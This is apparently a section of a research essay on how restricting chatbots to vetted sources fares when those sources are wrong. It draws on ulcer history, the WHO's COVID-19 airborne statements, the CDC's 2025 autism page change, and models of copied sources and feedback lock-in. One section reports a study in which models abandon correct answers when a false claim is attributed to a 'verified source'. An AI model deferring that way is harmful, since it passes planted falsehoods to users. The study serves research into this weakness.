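No published experiment appears to compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on both sides of a contested question and the other on only one. In the nearest work, researchers take a trained model and steer it towards particular opinions. According to Ceron and colleagues, this has slightly shifted models' political leanings. But those models had already been trained on both sides, so the work can't show how a model trained on only one would behave.

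In the biology experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same amount of text, with and without the filtered-out documents. Researchers could copy this design with documents arguing that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. They would need to check whether the filtered model still got the basic economics right, which side it favoured, and whether economists who hold the missing view thought it stated their case fairly. They could repeat the tests with a search tool, and again after fine-tuning, to see whether either made up for the filter.

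The researchers would also have to replace the removed documents with neutral ones about the minimum wage. Otherwise, if the filtered model handled the subject badly, they couldn't tell whether its training data lacked one side of the argument or just had too little about wages.

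## What happens when the vetted source is wrong

When a developer filters a system's training text or limits its search, the system's answers depend more on the sources that remain. If one of those sources is wrong, the system has less material that could reveal the mistake. The damage depends on how long the error goes uncorrected and whether anything else in the system's training text or search results contradicts it.

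Three medical cases give an idea of the time involved. People cite them because an authority was wrong, so they can't show how often authorities err. Two of them began before today's chatbots existed, so what a chatbot would have answered is partly guesswork.

### Stomach ulcers

In 1954 an American gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. He must have missed many infections. More than half of the population probably carried *Helicobacter pylori* at the time, according to a history of the research in *Helicobacter pylori* (2001), a reference book edited by Mobley, Mendz and Hazell. This bacterium is now known to be the main cause of ulcers. Palmer had used a staining method that doesn't show it well, and he cited a paper that had warned about the method.

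Doctors had largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers before Palmer's study, which is usually said to have ended research into it. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reports that of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before the study, four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause and 145 mentioned acid. Doctors doubted the bacterial explanation partly because early researchers had blamed the wrong microbes and others couldn't reproduce their results. Surgeons could also treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War, many doctors blamed stress.

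A chatbot limited to the medical literature of 1954 would have given acid as a cause of ulcers, and probably stress as well. Access to every paper then available on the subject would barely have changed its answer.

Access to everything ever written might not have helped much either. It would have turned up a 1940 study that found spiral bacteria in about 40% of stomach specimens. It might also have turned up John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958. He couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. To most readers, he would have looked much like the sellers of worthless cures. A careful curator would have left him out, and it would have been hard to call that a mistake on the evidence then available.

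The evidence changed after 1979, when the Australian pathologist Robin Warren began noticing spiral bacteria in stomach samples. In 1982 he and Barry Marshall tried to grow the bacteria from 100 patients. The first 34 cultures grew nothing because the laboratory threw them away after two days. The 35th stayed in the incubator over a long Easter weekend, and the bacteria grew. All 13 patients with ulcers in the duodenum, just below the stomach, were infected, as were 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers.

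Researchers in several countries confirmed the findings within about a year. Proving that antibiotics cured ulcers took several more years, because the early treatments often failed to clear the infection. By the turn of the century, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, Marshall and Warren's work had made the old acid theory obsolete. They won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

For roughly the first 30 years after Palmer's study, almost any chatbot would have given the wrong answer. The choice of sources began to matter in 1984, when Warren and Marshall published their results in the *Lancet*. A chatbot that could read medical journals could have reported the new evidence that year. One limited to textbooks and treatment guidelines would have blamed acid for ulcers until those were updated. In this case, the stricter list would have been responsible only for the delay after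 1984.

### The WHO and airborne COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) took much less time to correct itself about COVID-19, but people everywhere were relying on its advice. The question was whether the virus spreads only in droplets that soon fall to the ground or also in aerosols, tiny particles that can linger in the air. *Changing views of how COVID spreads* lists the agency's statements by date. The last column here gives hypothetical advice to a choir director from a chatbot limited to the WHO.

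| Date | The WHO's position | Advice to a choir director |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2020 | The virus spreads in droplets; no mention of aerosols | Keep singers more than a metre apart |
| 28 March 2020 | "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" | The same, since droplets quickly fall to the ground |
| 9 July 2020 | Aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" | Indoor practice may be risky |
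| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread can occur in such rooms | Indoor practice is risky |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can hang in the air or travel more than a metre | Keeping a metre apart may not be enough |
| 23 December 2021 | First use of the word "airborne" | The virus can be airborne |

The WHO took 103 days to contradict its flat denial that COVID-19 was airborne, 13 months to say that aerosols could travel further than a metre, and almost 21 months to use the word "airborne". According to Nogrady (2024), virologists now accept that the virus spreads mostly through small inhaled particles.

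In March 2020, a chatbot with open search could have found reports that the virus might be airborne, along with plenty of nonsense. The evidence was incomplete, so the WHO could reasonably have told people that it didn't know, but it made the mistake of presenting a guess as a fact.

Even with no other source, a chatbot could avoid repeating that mistake by writing "the WHO said on 28 March that the virus is not airborne" instead of "the virus is not airborne." The attributed version is true even though the WHO's claim was false. Readers would learn whose judgement it is and how old it is, but the choir director still wouldn't know whether to cancel Thursday's practice.

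The table also assumes that the chatbot always had the WHO's latest page. Suppose a service copied the agency's advice into a closed corpus in April 2020 and reviewed it once a year. Until April 2021, it would have kept telling people that the virus wasn't airborne, even though the WHO had stopped ruling out airborne spread nine months earlier.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved away from the evidence on vaccines and autism. For years it had told readers that research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" (HealthDay, *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage*, 2025). On 19 November, it changed its page to say that the statement "Vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *CDC website changed to contradict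 scientific conclusion that vaccines don’t cause autism*, 2025).

No new discovery prompted the change. The CDC is part of the health department run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has often expressed doubts about vaccines. In Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*, a department spokesman said the page now reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". The new text also claimed that studies hadn't ruled out a link. A writer could make that careful-sounding claim about almost anything, because no set of studies can rule out every conceivable effect.

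The agency revised its statement again in July 2026, before Senator Bill Cassidy agreed to support the nominee for CDC director. *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported that the page still described the claim that vaccines don't cause autism as not evidence-based. By then the misleading wording had been up for eight months. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had not produced evidence of a link between vaccines and autism as of August.

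This case is awkward for developers because the CDC is on almost everybody's list of good sources. OpenAI's sample search prompt, for example, names it alongside the WHO.

The CDC case also reverses the usual advice to keep a collection up to date. With ulcers and COVID-19, a chatbot did better the sooner it picked up the latest version. On 20 November 2025, a chatbot that fetched the current CDC page would have got the misleading text, while an archive as outdated as the Icelandic one would still have held the correct answer.

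The page even contradicted itself, because it kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" with an asterisk. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes the footnote's explanation that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee, a post Cassidy held. A retrieval system that splits pages into sections, as GOV.UK Chat does, might fetch the heading without the footnote, or the new text without the heading. Two parents could then get opposite answers on the same day, both with links to the same page.

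A list-keeper could remove the CDC's whole site, but that would also remove its useful pages on other diseases, so removing only this page would be more precise. Either way, an American company would be publicly overruling its own government and might face the kind of political pressure that NewsGuard did.

An anecdote can't show how chatbots in general handled the change. In Wichita Liberty's *Updated*, a blogger evaluated the CDC's new page with Claude's help and concluded that the old version was accurate and that the new one contradicted decades of research. But the blogger had set out to assess the page. A parent who asks whether vaccines are safe may get a summary of whatever the search returns, and a chatbot that can retrieve only the CDC's pages can check them only against its training.

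### Whether the model would notice

A model trained on decades of vaccine research might detect that an approved page is wrong. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) studied source deference, a model's tendency to adopt a claim because of the authority behind it. They tested how readily models give up a correct answer when a source contradicts it.

Eight models answered trivia questions, first with no source cited and then with a short note that attributed a false answer to "the verified source". The last column of the table covers only questions that a model had answered correctly the first time.

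| Model | Wrong without the note | Wrong with the note | Correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 9.4% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 53.2% | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 18.2% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 22.9% | 71.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 10.0% | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 25.1% | 50.3% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.6% |

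Seven of the eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely abandoned its correct answers, although the researchers' software could read only about 77% of its replies. Its result suggests that strong deference isn't inevitable.

Four of the eight models, including Grok and GPT-5.4, were much harder to sway when the false answer came from a user who claimed to be an expert. On 1,024 questions, the note about a verified source raised Grok's rate of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, while the self-described expert raised it by only 0.8. Developers train models not to agree with whatever users tell them, but Kumar and Chopra conclude that this training doesn't protect a model against a bad source.

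The results don't transfer directly to contested questions. Nearly all the questions were trivia, and the note was a single sentence in the prompt, not a page the model had found by searching. Deferring to a verified source is also often sensible. A model can't detect that the researchers have lied to it, and deferring would have corrected its mistakes if the note had been true. A model was probably trained on so much text about vaccines that one page wouldn't change its answer. It would have less training text on an obscure dispute, and might defer more.

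Still, the note's wording mattered in all five models with public weights. Phrasing it as a hesitant suggestion changed the fewest answers, and the "verified source" wording changed the most. A developer who tells a model that its approved pages are verified may therefore make it worse at spotting their errors. Giving the publisher's name and the date instead might do less harm, though the experiment didn't test that.

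Kumar and Chopra also tried to reduce the deference by altering the models' internal activity. They identified a pattern associated with a source's endorsement and removed it while the model was answering. Qwen's rate of following the false source fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. GPT-OSS's rate fell only from 59.9% to 44.0%, and Gemma's changed little. The researchers didn't check whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source, and a chatbot that ignored its vetted sources would defeat the purpose of vetting them.

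### Sources that copy one another

A list-keeper might hope to limit the damage by approving more sources. Whether this works depends on where they get their information.

Suppose a chatbot's vetted sources are a national health agency, which is right 90% of the time, and four newspapers that take their health advice from the agency. If the chatbot goes with the majority of the five, it is still right 90% of the time. When the agency is wrong, the reader sees five citations for the mistake instead of one.

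Now suppose three sources are each right only 80% of the time but reach their conclusions independently. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, almost as often as the better agency.

| Sources on the list | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One agency, right 90% of the time | 90% |
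| The same agency and four sources that copy it | 90% |
| Three independent sources, each right 80% of the time | 89.6% |
| Five independent sources, each right 80% of the time | 94.2% |
| Five sources, each right 80% of the time, that copy one another | 80% |

Five mediocre sources are therefore more accurate than one good agency if they are independent, but clearly less accurate if they always copy one another. Real sources fall somewhere in between. If the five copy one another on half of the questions and work independently on the rest, the majority is right 87.1% of the time. They would have to copy on fewer than about 30% of questions to be more accurate than the agency.

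Copying also makes agreement less informative. When five independent sources give the same answer, it is right 99.9% of the time. Five copies always agree, but their answer is right only 80% of the time. A reader who sees five matching citations can't tell whether the sources are independent or copied.

This arithmetic favours the open web only when each source is right more often than not. If three independent sources are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, so consulting all three is less reliable than consulting one. On a subject where most pages are propaganda, or where one campaign has published the same story on 37 sites, a single careful agency is the better choice.

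Vetting can undo its own benefits. If vetters reject any source that contradicts the official position, the approved sources will agree with each other because of how they were chosen. Similarly, the 162 papers in the ulcer literature came from many hospitals and several countries, yet nearly all left out the same possibility. The CDC case was better in this respect, because many researchers had studied vaccines and autism over decades, and their papers didn't change when the agency's page did. A list that included those papers would at least have shown the chatbot that sources disagreed.

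### Zollman's doctors

Philosophers have used computer models to study how communities get stuck on a wrong answer. Zollman (2007) found in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* that scientists can be more reliable as a group when they know less about each other's results.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the model with doctors who choose between two drugs. The old drug works for 50% of patients. The new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors don't know that, and think it may be slightly worse. In each round, every doctor treats 1,000 patients with whichever drug she thinks is better. She then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

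The new drug will sometimes have an unlucky run. If every doctor sees every result, the bad run can persuade all of them to go back to the old drug. Nobody then tests the new one, so nobody can discover the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, the bad results spread slowly, and some doctors may keep using the new drug long enough for its advantage to show. However, a poorly connected group takes longer to agree.

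Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with other numbers and found that the benefit was fragile. With six doctors and a drug that worked for 51% of patients, the poorly connected group reached the right answer only about two percentage points more often. At 53% or above there was effectively no difference. The benefit also shrank when the doctors treated more patients per round. They conclude that telling scientists to share less is poor general advice. The models consistently supported a more modest claim, that a community does better if its members keep different opinions for a while.

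Zollman's favourite historical example is also in doubt. He argued that too many people had read and believed Palmer's ulcer study. But if doctors had mostly given up on bacteria as a cause of ulcers before 1954, as Radomski and colleagues found, the study can't have been the reason. They doubt that anyone will easily find a better example. Experiments with people do provide some evidence. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes one in which groups did better when members saw each other's solutions only every third round than when they saw them all the time.

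Zollman's doctors benefit from seeing less because they each see *different* results. This doesn't support restricting sources, because a chatbot that gives millions of people the same approved source has the opposite effect, and resembles the group in which everyone hears the bad news at once. The comparison applies mainly to users who go on to produce evidence, such as researchers deciding what to study, rather than to patients asking about ulcers.

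### Feedback between chatbots and their users

Chatbots also learn from the people they advise, which could make an error harder to correct. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback can leave a whole population stuck on a false belief.

A user might think, on weak evidence, that a supplement prevents colds. If her conversations help to train the next version of the chatbot, making it slightly more favourable to the supplement, she may ask it again, take its answer as independent support and grow more confident. But the answer partly reflects her own opinion, so she has counted that opinion twice. The version after that then learns from her increased confidence.

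Qiu and colleagues model this mathematically, with each user repeatedly making her own measurements of an unknown quantity. The outcome depends on three numbers: the number of users, the weight the chatbot gives each user's belief, and the weight each user gives the chatbot's. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if the product of the three is 1 or less, but if it is more than 1, everyone becomes certain of a wrong value, however many measurements they make. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 in each direction give a product of 1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1), and weights of 0.11 give 1.21.

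By that standard, ChatGPT's audience would have passed the threshold long ago. But the weights probably don't stay the same as the audience grows, and Qiu and colleagues point out that people pay less attention to each member of a larger group. The model also leaves out chatbots that learn from sources other than their users, and users who check facts.

The researchers then simulated 100 people, each with a small AI model, and had them repeatedly consult a chatbot that had access to all their opinions. On four topics from an internet debating forum, the simulated people started out divided but ended up clustered near one extreme. The topics were matters of opinion, such as whether population decline is good for the young, so the result shows that views became less varied, not that they became less accurate.

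Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three updates they could study, but over the full year variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed downwards after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary and aren't sure why the drops occurred.

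If the hypothesis is right, a curated list could help by bringing in evidence from outside the loop, such as laboratory results and hospital records, which don't change because people have been talking to a chatbot. The list would lose that advantage if the people who write the approved pages used the same chatbot to summarise the evidence. The chatbot's mistakes could then return to it as vetted material, and a model that gives verified sources more weight might be even harder to correct.

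### Whether authorities still err less often

Supporters of vetted lists can accept all three cases and still think the lists are worth having. The WHO corrected itself, if slowly, and gastroenterologists changed their minds within a few years of seeing strong evidence. May Chu, an epidemiologist quoted in Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), says the agency tends to be conservative because it wants to avoid publishing claims that later prove wrong. That is a good general policy, but the WHO's flat denial in March 2020 hardly followed it.

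Supporters of curated sources can also argue that the open web is wrong more often. The false claim that vaccines cause autism was widespread long before the CDC gave it any support. In April 2025, seven months before the CDC changed its website, 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025). A chatbot limited to the CDC would have protected its users from that claim for years.

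Opponents can reply that authorities need outside help to correct their mistakes. Warren and Marshall had to publish their results where other doctors would read them, and the correction would have taken longer if everyone had relied on sources that reported only the accepted view. An authority's mistake also reaches all of its readers at once, whereas mistakes on the open web are more scattered unless someone has planted them. A good record doesn't guarantee that a source will stay accurate, since the CDC's page had been reliable until it changed.

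Researchers could settle much of this by drawing a random sample of, say, 500 health claims from official websites as they stood ten years ago, without looking at how each had turned out. This would avoid the bias of starting from famous mistakes. Specialists would then judge which claims later evidence had overturned, and how long each had stayed up. The same AI model could answer questions about all 500 subjects three times, using only the official pages, then a list of independent sources, then archived copies of the open web. The comparison would need to weigh the harm from wrong answers as well as count them, because a mistake about an epidemic that stays up for three months can do more harm than a mistake about a rare allergy that stays up for ten years.

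The main obstacle is hindsight, because current models learned in training that COVID-19 is airborne and that bacteria cause ulcers. They might give the right answer even when the old pages were wrong. The researchers would need models trained only on text from before each correction, or claims that were corrected after a current model's training ended.

A smaller experiment on the CDC's page would take a few days. Researchers could give several current models either the old version or the new one, with and without a label calling it verified, and ask whether vaccines cause autism. They could then repeat the question with a search tool that reaches other medical sources. If the models answered correctly when given only the new page, their training would be protecting users from this mistake. If they needed the search tool to answer correctly, restricting them to a strict list of sources would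 remove that protection.
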